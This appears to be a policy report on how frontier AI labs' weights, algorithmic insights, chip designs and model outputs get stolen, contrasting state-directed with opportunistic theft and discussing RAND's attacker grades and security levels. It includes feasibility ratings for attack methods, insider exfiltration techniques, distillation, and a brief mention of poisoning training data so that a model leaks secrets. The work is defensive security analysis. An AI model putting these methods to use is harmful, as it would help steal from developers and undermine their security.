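# State-directed and opportunistic theft: what each means for securing frontier AI

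## What can be stolen from an AI developer

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, own things that other companies and governments want. Most of these are files or ideas, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so the owner may find out late or never. Some thieves work for an intelligence service that has told them what to get. Others act for themselves, such as an engineer who wants to found a company or a firm that wants to catch up with a competitor. The publicly known cases include both kinds of thief, and most involve recipients in China.

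The difference affects what a developer should buy. Suppose a lab has money for one more security measure. It could pay for software that raises an alarm when an employee downloads an unusual number of internal files, or it could cut the servers that hold its models off from the internet. The alarm may well catch an engineer who is stocking up before a move to a rival. It will probably miss a foreign service that has broken into the servers directly and never touches an employee's account. Isolating the servers makes that break-in much harder, but it does little about the engineer, whose job takes him inside the isolated network every morning. (The two cases run together when a foreign service recruits the engineer.)

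A thief can steal four kinds of asset from an AI developer: the weights of its trained models, the know-how behind those models, the infrastructure and chip designs they run on, and the answers they give to customers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives an example that involves all four. A company has worked out a training recipe, a specific combination of techniques and settings that lets it reach a given level of capability with far less computing power than its competitors need. The recipe exists in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who devised it.

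### Model weights

Running the recipe produces weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which amount to one very large file. An earlier study of how to protect weights (RAND, 2024) put frontier models at terabytes. This size helps the defender because a large file takes time to send. At 100 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file takes nearly two days, which gives the lab a chance to notice. At ten gigabits per second it takes under half an hour, so a lab that wants this protection has to limit how fast its servers can send data out.

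Few people who use a model's weights need to read the whole file. Researchers can run experiments through an interface that does not permit copying, and the lab can keep the file on guarded servers and off laptops. A thief then has to get into those servers or go through someone who administers them. Companies have still lost control of weights. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count are about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

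### Algorithmic insights

The recipe is an example of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, meaning techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Some apply before or during training, such as a rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's judgements of its answers. Others make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes chips, raw data, model weights and anything already public.

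Insights spread through a company in the ordinary course of work. In one of the study's scenarios, a researcher on the data team asks a colleague over Slack how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. The colleague pastes the complete recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she saves the document to her laptop. An attacker now needs only one of those employees' accounts, or the laptop, to steal a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. The company keeps no log of who opened what, so it cannot work out afterwards how many copies exist.

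According to the study, four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect, and one is its size. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is still very little data. Fifty thousand lines at forty characters each take up two megabytes, a millionth of the size of a two-terabyte weight file. The valuable part is often smaller still. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. Amodei was asking for government help at the time and had some reason to overstate the figure, but the secrets would be very valuable for their size even if the true figure were lower.

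Another property is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. Both the researchers who devised the recipe and the engineers who operate it need the insight, and a thief can approach any of them. The medium also matters because it affects how the insight can be stolen. An intruder or a departing employee can copy the recipe's code from a repository. The document can leave as an attachment, a printout or a photograph of a screen. A researcher can reveal what they remember in conversation, perhaps with a friendly stranger at a conference or in a job interview with a competitor, and securing the repository and documents does not prevent this.

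The last of the four is observability, or how much an outsider can infer from the product. A training trick may leave no visible sign, but competitors could easily notice and imitate the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

Two further properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks; a method that works only on one company's unusual hardware is a poor target. Shelf life is how long it stays useful and unknown to others, and estimates vary a good deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds a sixfold yearly fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic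 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which analyses models from 2023 to 2025, puts the yearly fall at 16 to 60 times. That estimate counts improvements made after the main training run and covers only the computing power later models need to reach a level that others have already reached.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a lead the recipe provides. If it cuts computing costs to a third, its owner stays ahead until the rest of the field becomes three times as efficient. In general, a *k*-fold saving in a field that improves *g*-fold a year gives a lead of log *k* / log *g* years. For a threefold saving, that is twelve months at the slowest of these rates, about seven months at Epoch AI's, and between three and five months at the fastest. This calculation assumes that the field's other advances make the recipe redundant. If the recipe can be combined with them, whoever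 holds it keeps the threefold saving until someone else finds the same trick.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information a thief would have to take to steal it. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They base this judgement on a workshop of twenty specialists, not a count of actual thefts, but it is hard to dispute for anything they say a person could pick up from a brief conversation or a glimpsed screen.

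The labs behave as if their methods were worth stealing. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A month later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share such data, and hoped it would help developers agree on limits to the pace of progress. A loss curve shows how well a training method works without revealing the method, but it could help a thief decide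 which developer to target.

### Infrastructure and chip designs

Training a large model requires keeping thousands of chips working on one calculation. Developers write their own software to divide the work, move data between chips and recover when a chip fails. Some also design their own chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units. The secrets here are circuit designs, specifications, network layouts and the source code of programs that run close to the hardware. This category overlaps with insights, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place several techniques of this kind, including one that reorganises a calculation so that the chip reads and writes memory less often. The recipe's code may depend on the developer's own software, and if so, it would run slowly or not at all for a thief who took only the recipe.

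Much of this material sits in the same repositories and document stores as the recipe, and an employee can copy it in the same way. A developer that designs a chip also has to send the design to a manufacturer and share specifications with suppliers, so a thief can try to steal from those companies instead. To use a stolen chip design, the recipient needs a factory able to make the chip or a manufacturer willing to make it, which is hard to secure for leading-edge chips. Software is easier to use, though a recipient with different chips may have to rewrite much of it.

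### Model outputs

A developer sells its models' answers, so a thief can get them by opening an account. A competitor can then train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation at scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). People disagree about whether this counts as theft.

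A developer can look for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but it has less control over what honest customers do with the model's answers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations with a model as harder to stop than querying the model directly. Someone using either method can see what the model can do and train another model to imitate it, but has to work out the training recipe separately.

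### What the recipient needs

Stolen weights can be used immediately. RAND lists only two requirements: enough computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights file. Whoever has the weights can then run the model without the owner's monitoring, or train it further for purposes the owner would have refused. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

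Whoever obtains only the training recipe still needs chips, data and engineers capable of carrying out a large training run. However, the recipe can be used to build one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company that had stolen the technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model it trained from then on considerably more useful. Stolen weights lose value as the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls. At Epoch AI's rate of a sixfold reduction per year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and a competitor may by then have trained an equivalent model without stealing anything.

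Training a frontier model seems to take less computing power than many people had assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer, according to remarks by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations would occupy about 8,000 of them for a year. That is out of reach for individuals and most start-ups, but a large technology company or a government could manage it. McCandlish also credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains in capability, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report. That makes the recipe a more attractive target for anyone who already has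 the chips.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the last run of its V3 model, a figure it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the hardware served many projects. But a thief who has the recipe can skip many of the failed experiments that went into finding it.

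The recipe may be worth very little to a thief with too few chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become worthwhile only in large ones. A thief with few chips could try such a method, see no gain and wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

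A lab can therefore reasonably protect its weights and its insights to different standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a company that secures its weights against leading intelligence services but protects its insights much less, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That seems right if the worry is misuse by anyone who obtains a finished model. It is less convincing if the likely recipient already trains large models of its own, because that recipient can use the insights and may gain more from them than from any single set of weights. An engineer who steals the insights usually cannot use them without an employer, investor or government that has the chips.

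## State-directed and opportunistic theft defined

State-directed theft is theft that a government body orders, steers or pays for, usually with a named target. Opportunistic theft is theft that an individual or firm begins for its own gain, without instruction from a government. For example, an engineer commits opportunistic theft if he takes a training recipe for his own gain and then looks for a job with someone who has the chips to use it. The same theft would be state-directed if a government body had asked for the recipe in advance. These labels describe how a theft came about, not how much damage it does.

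### Five questions

To tell state-directed theft from opportunistic theft, it helps to ask who starts the theft, who chooses the target, who pays, who receives what is stolen, and what happens when the first attempt fails.

A state-directed theft usually starts with tasking, an instruction from an intelligence service to obtain particular information. The service chooses the target because someone in government wants it, so the target may be something the thief would never have thought worth taking. An opportunistic thief starts on his own, often when he is about to change jobs, and chooses from what he can already access.

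Payment points to state direction only if a government body pays for the theft itself. A salary from a new employer doesn't count, and neither does a research grant that the thief later wins using stolen results. Who receives the files is even weaker evidence, because a thief acting on their own initiative can give them to a state laboratory, and an intelligence service can tell its agent to deliver them to a private company.

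For a defender, the most important difference between the two kinds of theft is what happens after an attempt fails. An engineer acting alone whose downloads set off an alarm will probably lose his job and his access, which ends the threat from him. If he was working for an intelligence service, the service still wants the file, so it may approach one of his colleagues or break into the network. The company only learns which kind of theft it faced if it notices the next attempt.

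International lawyers apply a stricter test. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) explain that a state is responsible for a private person's conduct if that person acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions can be brief, but they must cover the operation in question. On the majority view, the state must control the particular operation from start to finish, including having the power to make it fail. Some lawyers would accept "overall control" of an organised group, where the state supports the group and helps plan its activities. Encouraging, funding or tolerating hackers is not enough. This report's definition of state-directed theft is wider because it includes a government that pays for a theft and leaves the planning to the thief. A security planner mainly needs to know whether a government's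 money and patience are behind an attack, which can be true even when a court would not hold the government responsible.

Not every theft by a state employee is state-directed. According to Chen and colleagues, a state is responsible for officials who exceed their orders while acting in an official capacity, but not for officials who act privately. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has surveyed 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. It describes military units that appeared to steal commercial technology and pass it to private companies for cash or favours, until Xi Jinping clamped down. Kozy told a US congressional commission that an early disciplinary drive under Xi had also reduced moonlighting at the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service (*Adam Kozy Testimony*, 2022). A moonlighting officer who steals for a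 friend's company is an opportunistic thief, though he may have a state's hacking tools.

### Encouragement, tolerance and later use

A government can be involved in a theft without ordering it. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) proposed a spectrum of state responsibility for cyberattacks, ranging from ignoring an attack to encouraging, supporting or conducting it.

In state-encouraged theft, the thief acts on their own initiative but is encouraged by state rewards, which can include grants, government purchases or places on a talent programme that recruits experts from abroad. The best-known such programme is China's Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites 2019 press reporting that 600 of the programme's recruits worked for American companies. After US investigators began to examine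 the programme, the Chinese government removed a list of members from the internet. It launched a successor, the National High-end Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan, whose targets include senior staff at well-known international companies. Joining such a programme isn't theft, but it creates a risk of theft because applicants have to show what they can bring, and the most impressive thing they have may belong to their employer.

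ITIF's account of Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola and later at Eastman Chemical, shows how the rewards can work. She agreed to pass secret formulas for food-can coatings to a Chinese company, Weihai Jinhong Group. In return, the company would pay her and help her win awards from Thousand Talents and a provincial programme. She and the company also received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for a joint business. In ITIF's account, no official asks for the formulas. A jury convicted her in 2021 of crimes including economic espionage, the US offence of stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent. A conviction doesn't establish that the government ordered the theft, because the offence doesn't require such an order.

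The case of Yu Long, an engineer at United Technologies, is harder to classify. Long applied to Thousand Talents in 2013, and the Chinese side asked him for documents from his work to support the claims in his application. The request would look much the same whether the officials wanted the documents themselves, and so were directing a theft, or only wanted to check his record, and so were encouraging one.

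State-tolerated theft is theft that a government knows about and does not stop, but has not been proven to have ordered. When US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, they used wording that fits this category: "likely with Chinese government awareness". The label is provisional, because a leaked order would reclassify the theft as state-directed.

A government may also obtain files that someone stole from a company for private reasons. The theft is still opportunistic, even though the government now has the files, because nothing the government does later can change why the theft happened. International law is similar. Chen and colleagues explain that a state takes on responsibility for a private act afterwards only if its leadership clearly acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. Approving of the act or passively benefiting from it is not enough.

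In China, what a private thief steals could reach the state through the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Articles 12 and 14 let the intelligence services entrust work to individuals and organisations and require their help, and Article 9 provides for rewards for significant contributions. Anyone who obstructs the services risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that the law gives people no explicit right to refuse and does not distinguish obstruction from merely failing to help.

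A company in China that held stolen model weights would therefore find it hard to refuse a request for them. But the text of the law may matter less than it seems. In the Swedish briefing *Kinas underrättelselag*, Carlsson (2025) argues that the law confirmed an existing practice and that the pressure to comply comes from the state's power over people. Someone with family or property in China can face that pressure whatever their citizenship. According to prosecutors cited by CSIS, the Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979, decades before the 2017 law.

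The law also cannot help an investigator tell whether a particular theft was state-directed, because it applies equally to a Chinese engineer acting on an intelligence service's instructions and to one who has never met an intelligence officer.

### Five invented cases

Suppose an engineer copies files for a start-up he is planning, and six months later applies to a talent programme. He started the theft and chose the files, and his own company received them. If he first heard of the programme after copying them, the theft was opportunistic. If he was counting on an award when he took them, it was state-encouraged. An investigator would want to know when he began drafting the application. (The former Google engineer Linwei Ding is the best-known real example of this pattern.)

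If an intelligence officer asks an engineer for a specific document and the engineer takes it, the theft is state-directed, even if he agreed only for the money. If he also takes a folder of chip designs on his own initiative, hoping for a bonus, that part is closer to state-encouraged theft, since nobody asked for the folder. A company that finds both missing should pay most attention to the document, because it is better evidence of what the intelligence service wanted than a folder the engineer took because he could reach it.

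When a firm copies a competitor's model, the theft is state-tolerated if a ministry knows about it and could stop it but doesn't. It becomes state-encouraged if the firm expected the ministry to reward the result, for instance with cheap computing power. The ministry might also use the state's own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from the victim's attempts to stop it. Chen and colleagues report a suggestion that such shielding could make the state legally responsible.

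An intelligence service may contact a thief only after the theft, perhaps because he has been boasting about what he has. The original theft is still opportunistic, but anything he later takes at the service's request is state-directed, so one person can commit both kinds. The company should find out quickly whether he still works there, because he could now be taking instructions from the service.

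Finally, if a state-owned firm hires a whole research team from a lab and asks for no files, there may be no theft at all. The Hoover Institution describes technology transfer as a spectrum of legitimacy and treats it as illegitimate once it involves coercion, misappropriation, theft or espionage. Offering people better jobs is legitimate. If one of the researchers brings the training recipe unasked, the theft is opportunistic, or state-encouraged if a state award prompted him to take it. State ownership of the firm alone does not make the theft state-directed. A manager who promises a bonus for reproducing the old lab's results within a month comes close to ordering a theft, even if he never mentions files. Whether that theft would be state-directed depends on whether he was acting for the government or for the business.

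### The case that the main threat is state-directed

Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi argue in *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) that China has for decades run an elaborate system to spot foreign technologies, acquire them by all conceivable means, and turn them into weapons and competitive goods. ITIF and Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US intelligence officer who collects Chinese espionage cases, take a similar view. Their work is about technology in general. Applying the argument to AI labs requires four premises.

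1. *The Chinese government wants what AI labs have.* It has published technology priorities for decades. ITIF points to a programme from 1986 that pursued supercomputing and to the Made in China 2025 plan, which included next-generation information technology. The trouble is that published priorities also tell ambitious engineers where the grants will be, so they would lead to state-encouraged theft even if no service ever gave an order. Nor is theft the only way to pursue them. Munoz, in *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a review of the book for a CIA journal, notes that it covers overt channels as well as covert ones.

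2. *Intelligence services carry out most of the theft.* Eftimiades has documented 855 cases and attributes half to the MSS and almost 30 percent to the military, according to Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025). CSIS found that Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49 percent of the incidents where it could identify the actor and intent. But these shares depend heavily on what goes into the count. The CSIS survey focuses on intelligence officers and their agents, and leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by US companies against Chinese entities. At most 110 of its 224 incidents directly involved state employees. If all the lawsuits were added as private thefts, the share would fall below 8 percent. That is too low, since some of the suits will be unfounded and others may have a hidden state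 link, but it shows how little weight the 49 percent can bear.

3. *The state can enlist people who are not spies.* Puglisi, in *Anna Puglisi Testimony Before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee*, said that Chinese scientists and businesspeople have to respond when the security services ask them for information, whatever their personal views. ITIF gives the example of Xu Zewei, whom Italian police arrested in 2025 at the request of the United States. In its account, Xu worked for a private company while taking hacking direction from the MSS's Shanghai bureau. This premise seems right as a statement of what the state can do. It leaves open how often the state does it, and an engineer settled in California can also say no or go to the FBI.

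4. *A few thefts by a state could do more harm than many by individuals.* A service can attack well-guarded weights that an ordinary employee could never copy, and can give them to an organisation with the chips to run them. This is probably the best reason to put states first, because it would hold even if state-directed thefts were rare. It is much weaker for algorithmic insights. A valuable recipe may be a few lines long, and an engineer can carry it to the same organisation without any help from a service.

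### The case that the main threat is ambitious insiders and firms

Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, asked how much of the danger was "really state-directed" in *China's Amateur Spying Problem* (The Diplomat, 2011). He accepted that Chinese intelligence stole technology, but thought it played a secondary role in economic and industrial espionage. In *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States* (2016), he complained that observers were confusing the intelligence services with amateurs, meaning scientists, engineers and businesspeople who secretly collect technology. A similar argument might apply to AI labs.

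1. *Few of the people convicted of stealing commercial technology worked with an intelligence service.* Mattis counted four out of 29 in an FBI list of successful prosecutions for economic espionage-related crimes between 2008 and 2010. The obvious objection is that amateurs are easier to catch. If investigators caught them five times as often as they caught agents of a service, the 25 amateurs and four agents in the list would represent 25 amateurs for every 20 agents. The agents would be in the majority once the ratio passed a little over six to one. Nobody knows the real ratio. Eftimiades himself, in Breaking Defense (2020), asked whether the 595 cases he then had were 90 percent or 10 percent of the total.

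2. *Chinese intelligence services mostly want military secrets.* The big cases Mattis described involved submarine propulsion and a command system for Taiwan's forces. That was in 2011, however, and AI is useful to armies and intelligence services as well as to businesses. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of incidents were attempts to get commercial technology and 29 percent military technology. Mattis's own emphasis may have shifted too. A book he wrote with Matthew Brazil describes professional Chinese intelligence services focused on state-sponsored technology theft, according to Axios' *New book unveils China's formidable spy agencies* (2020).

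3. *Insiders have both access and a market.* An AI engineer may know something worth millions to a competitor, and the job gives him access to it every day. He doesn't need a spy to point this out. A defender of the state-directed view could reply that the market exists partly because of state money, as it did for You. That is a fair point about causes, but You's methods were those of an insider. She photographed her computer screen to get round security measures, and uploaded files to her own Google account when she learned that Eastman planned to fire her.

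4. *Pressure on Beijing would not stop most of it.* Mattis observed that blaming the Chinese government implies that foreign governments can press it to change. The best evidence against this premise is the agreement of 2015, in which Presidents Obama and Xi said their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the hacking of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese state-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by mid-2016, according to ITIF. CSIS also found a sharp dip in reported incidents after the agreement. But FireEye's count begins more than two years before the agreement, so other causes may have contributed, and ITIF quotes the analyst Adam Segal's warning that the hackers may simply have become stealthier. The CSIS dip reversed within a year. In any case, the promise covered hacking, and an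 engineer who walks out with files would not have been affected.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their figures suggest. The system that Hannas and colleagues describe includes You, because state funding was available for what she stole. She would not be among Mattis's four, because no intelligence service appears in her case. People like her may account for much of the gap between the figures, and a lab that wants to stop them needs controls on its own employees whichever side is right about the Chinese state. The two sides do give different advice about a persistent attacker who doesn't work at the lab.

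### What each model predicts

The two models predict different behaviour, mostly because they differ in who chooses the target and who still wants it after a failed attempt. State-encouraged theft should look opportunistic in its methods and timing, but its targets should follow published state priorities, and it should decline if the rewards stop. Firms whose government tolerates theft have little to fear at home, so they can work openly and on a large scale, and they should stop soon after the government tells them to.

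No single observation can settle whether a theft was state-directed, because an insider working for a state may also wait until his last week at work to copy anything, and a rich competitor may also try several times. Several observations together are more informative. For example, if someone takes a document that no competitor could use, and a break-in aimed at the same project follows a month after his arrest, an intelligence service is the more likely explanation.

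| | State-directed theft | Opportunistic theft |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | What a government lacks, including things with no commercial value or outside the insider's normal work | What the thief can already reach and a new employer, investor or customer would value |
| Methods | Several routes to the same target, such as recruiting an insider, hacking the network or going through a supplier; serious efforts to stay hidden | Personal cloud accounts, photographs, memory; for firms, hiring a competitor's staff or using its product; concealment often crude |
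| Timing | Follows the government's needs and can continue for years while an insider stays in the job | Clusters around resignations, dismissals, job offers and the founding of companies |
| Persistence | A new attempt by another person or route after a failure | Usually ends when the thief loses access, though a firm may try again if it is cheap |
| Response to deterrence | Convicting one agent changes little; pressure on the government may reduce theft or push it into stealthier methods | Falls when thieves expect to be caught and punished; agreements between governments have little effect |

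## How attacker strength is graded, and where insiders fall on the scale

A company that doesn't know who might steal from it can still decide how strong an attacker it wants to withstand. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* grades attacks from OC1 to OC5 by their operational capacity, meaning the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind them. Each grade has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the defence needed to stop it. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker grades but set separate defence levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and rename the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5.

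| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial espionage organisations, disgruntled employees |
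| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover | Standard operations by leading intelligence services |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades; state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

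These figures are rough, and they understate what a state can do. An OC4 operation with 100 people and $10 million has $100,000 per person for the year, which would barely cover salaries in a rich country. But a state has already paid for its infrastructure and tools and reuses them, so, as RAND points out, one more attack costs it much less than developing the same capability from nothing.

RAND's claims for its levels get weaker towards the top. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, and an SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading services. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim it stops most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could achieve SL5 yet.

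To work out which defences belong at which level, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. Only two were experts on insider threats. RAND used their views to score how feasible each of 38 methods of attack was for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single attempt has at most a 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Success here means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. Five of the methods matter most for comparing insiders with other attackers:

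| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into helping | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw its maker doesn't know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many such flaws to hand | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

RAND generally places a defence at the lowest level whose matching attackers score more than 1 for the method in question. Its interviewees agreed fairly well about attackers up to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is less reliable at those upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

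### Strength is not sponsorship

The grades apply to operations, not organisations. A skilled criminal group mounts OC2 attacks when it wants easy victims and OC3 attacks when it is intent on a particular one. Intelligence services don't put their full strength into every operation either. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it cites a press report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. It expects only a handful of OC5 operations. A lab worried about a particular government still has to judge how badly that government wants what the lab has.

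Who ordered an attack also can't be inferred from its grade. A moonlighting intelligence officer is an opportunistic thief, but with his service's tools he may be able to steal things most criminals can't. If an intelligence service offers a lab's employee $5,000 for one document, the theft is state-directed but costs less than many OC2 operations.

Strength and sponsorship overlap at the top of the scale, because RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5 include state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Large companies therefore fit the scale poorly. A rival firm with 100 specialists and $10 million would match an OC4 operation in size, but its staff could go to prison and it would have no access to the phone network. It would also have ten times the people and money of an OC3 operation, the level where RAND puts industrial espionage organisations.

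### What the OC3 label hides

The crime syndicate in OC3 has skill and money but starts with no access to the company. The insider in the same category, whom RAND illustrates with a senior member of the research team, has much less skill and money but can already reach sensitive material. RAND explains in a footnote that it groups the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. SL3 therefore includes all the measures needed against both.

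That works for a company that can afford every SL3 measure. It is little help to a company that can afford only half of them, because which ones it should choose depends on whether it expects an engineer to leave with its files or criminals to break in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank the measures within a level, so each company has to set its own priorities.

RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and still be badly exposed to its own staff. Readers can miss this risk if they assume that OC3 attackers are rarer than OC2 attackers because they are stronger. OC3 includes insiders as well as crime syndicates with $1 million to spend on an attack, and every company has employees even if few will attract such a syndicate.

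The scale also fits individual insiders poorly. RAND defines each grade as including the abilities of the grades below it. A crime syndicate can do anything a lone hacker can, but a disgruntled researcher who has never broken into a computer cannot. The feasibility scores don't show this difference because the OC3 column gives the score of the most capable attacker in the group, so the 4 for finding an unknown software flaw is presumably the syndicate's. RAND also spreads insider threats across many of its methods, so there is no single score for an employee who decides on his own to steal.

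The most troublesome case is an employee whom an OC4 service has recruited. On his own he would be an OC3 attacker, but the operation he belongs to is OC4. If the service only pays him, it has changed his motive and perhaps his target, but he is about as likely to set off an alarm as before. If it also teaches him what the company monitors, or has a hacking team ready to use the access he provides, controls that would catch an engineer acting alone may fail.

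RAND's method puts defences against bribed and planted employees at different security levels, though the two pose much the same danger. Bribery scores 4 for OC3 attackers, so defences against it belong at SL3. Getting a trained candidate hired scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against planted employees belong at SL4. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues makes a similar split. It describes how ISL3 would constrain an employee recruited by a foreign service, but discusses planted operatives under ISL4 and concedes that detecting them remains difficult even at that level. The split makes sense as a measure of how hard each operation is to arrange, but once the person is at work, the company faces a trusted employee backed by a foreign service in either case.

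A planner can avoid most of these problems by recording access and strength separately. An engineer who copies files for his own start-up has an employee's access and one person's skill, while a crime syndicate has OC3 skill but no access. An engineer with the full help of an intelligence service has an employee's access and OC4 skill. He is more dangerous than the lone engineer and, for some assets, than the service would be without him.

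### What worried the experts in 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the scoring exercise for algorithmic insights with twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. Three had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, which work through people, and one in AI research. The experts answered yes or no to whether each method of attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk, and the researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale. The researchers then compared the attackers' apparent strength with that of the defences to find levels of defence that were too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts to understand the reasoning behind the ratings.

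The resulting list has 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from the 2024 framework. Five of the six additions cover ways to steal insights that people can see, hear or remember: watching someone's screen, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, drawing a secret out of someone in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

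The experts worried most about human-intelligence methods, particularly employees giving something away by accident, for example in a casual conversation or a conference talk. They also judged that even OC1 attackers could use several methods that depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, including deceiving staff, using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and learning secrets from former employees.

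The 2024 scores give OC1 and OC2 attackers a 1 for every human-intelligence method, whereas the 2026 experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible at all five grades. The panels and lists of methods differed, but the change of asset from weights to insights probably explains much of the gap, since an amateur who could never steal the weights might still get a researcher to talk about her work. An attacker's grade is therefore a better guide to whether they can steal weights than to whether they can steal insights, and a lab can't assume that only strong attackers threaten its best ideas.

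The ratings are a small group's opinions about what could happen, not a count of thefts. They are also hard to check, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores instead covers compartmentalisation, the practice of limiting each person to the information their work requires. Readers can't tell from it how closely the experts agreed, or how much bribery by a foreign service worried them compared with careless talk.

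### AI tools and state-grade skill

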